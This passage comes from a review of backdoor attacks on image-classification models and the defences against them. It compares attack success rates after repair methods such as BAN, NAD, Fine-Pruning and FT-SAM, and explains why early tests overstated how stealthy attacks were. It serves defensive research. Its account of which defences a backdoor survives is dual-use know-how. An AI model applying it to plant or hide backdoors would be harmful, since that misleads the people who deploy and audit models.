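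The researchers then repaired four backdoored CIFAR-10 models with two published methods. BAN retrains a model while adding noise to its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate the internal attention maps of a clean model. They then searched the repaired models for new triggers that push the features in the backdoor direction.

| Attack | BAN: original trigger | BAN: new triggers | NAD: original trigger | NAD: new triggers |
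|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |

The original triggers' success rates mostly fell to about chance, but the new triggers succeeded on 63% to 87% of images. The paper's introduction instead gives a figure above 90%.

It is unclear how much of this success comes from the backdoor. Clean models are vulnerable to adversarial examples too, and Abad and colleagues didn't report the same search on one. They did show that the original triggers fail on clean models, but that doesn't show whether the search would fail too. Moving the features in the backdoor direction doesn't settle the question either, because that direction raises the target label's score, as does any successful adversarial example for that label.

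In another experiment that adds to this doubt, they retrained the backdoored models for five passes on the new triggers with correct labels, which should have made those triggers useless. On CIFAR-10, the triggers still worked on more than 95% of images for the BadNets, blended and WaNet models. Ordinary adversarial weakness could produce the same result, because it is hard to remove with so little retraining. Feng and colleagues' attack is better evidence that a backdoor can respond to several patterns, since a family of unseen patterns worked but patterns from outside it did no better than chance.

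Even so, the finding matters for defences that reconstruct a trigger. If the defender tests the repaired model only with the reconstructed pattern, a low attack success rate doesn't rule out other patterns that still work. But the existence of several triggers helps with detection, as Abad and colleagues point out. A program can detect the backdoor by finding any pattern that activates it, even if it isn't the attacker's exact pattern.

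### Why the early tests were narrow

These results seem to conflict with the claim that WaNet passed all known defences, but the original experiments weren't necessarily wrong. Neural Cleanse and STRIP work best against universal patches, so the input-aware attack and WaNet could pass both and still leave traces that a defender could find by measuring features or weights.

Fine-Pruning examines the inside of the model, but the attack papers plotted its results against the number of neurons deleted. Fine-tuning, the defense's second step, nearly eliminated both WaNet and the input-aware attack by itself in Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. Nguyen and Tran could have tested this step, since Liu and colleagues had included it in the defense in 2018.

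They couldn't have tested most of the other methods, because ANP dates from 2021, CLP from 2022, and RNP and FT-SAM from 2023. A claim to pass every known defence applies only to the defences known at the time, and later papers sometimes repeat such claims without the date.

Researchers have also tested defences narrowly. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only nine papers reported how stealthy the attacks were, and about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.

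### What still favours the attacker

The removal methods did less well on harder tasks. Xu and colleagues repeated part of their comparison on 200 ImageNet classes with a newer network, InceptionNeXt:

| Defence | Input-aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98% | 99.97% |
| CLP | 84.49% | 99.78% |
| I-BAU | 15.18% | 47.27% |
| FT-SAM | 0.68% | 0.66% |

CLP is the only one of the nine methods that works without clean images, so a customer who has none would have been left with an almost intact WaNet backdoor. FT-SAM was much more consistent. On road signs, it also cut both attacks' success rates to below 1%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 points for WaNet and 6.4 for the input-aware attack.

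Defenses can fail even with more clean data. In a test by Iwahana and colleagues, the input-aware attack still worked on 75.58% of images after Fine-Pruning with 5% of the road-sign training set.

The size of a backdoor's traces also depends on the network's design and on random variation between training runs. Tajalli and colleagues trained WaNet on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds, and the attack's success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. Runs with weaker backdoors had smaller traces. On a small vision transformer, a type of network that splits an image into patches and compares them, the success rate was only 22.12%. WaNet's features looked inconspicuous in that model mainly because the attack had failed. An attacker can retrain until a run succeeds, so the average run may understate the threat.

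On the full ImageNet dataset of 1,000 classes, Abad, Krček and colleagues found that only one of their 16 defences, Meta-Sift, kept attack success near zero and clean accuracy high with every network they tried. The 16 did not include FT-SAM. Meta-Sift works on the training data before training begins, so it can't help a customer who receives a finished WaNet or LIRA model.
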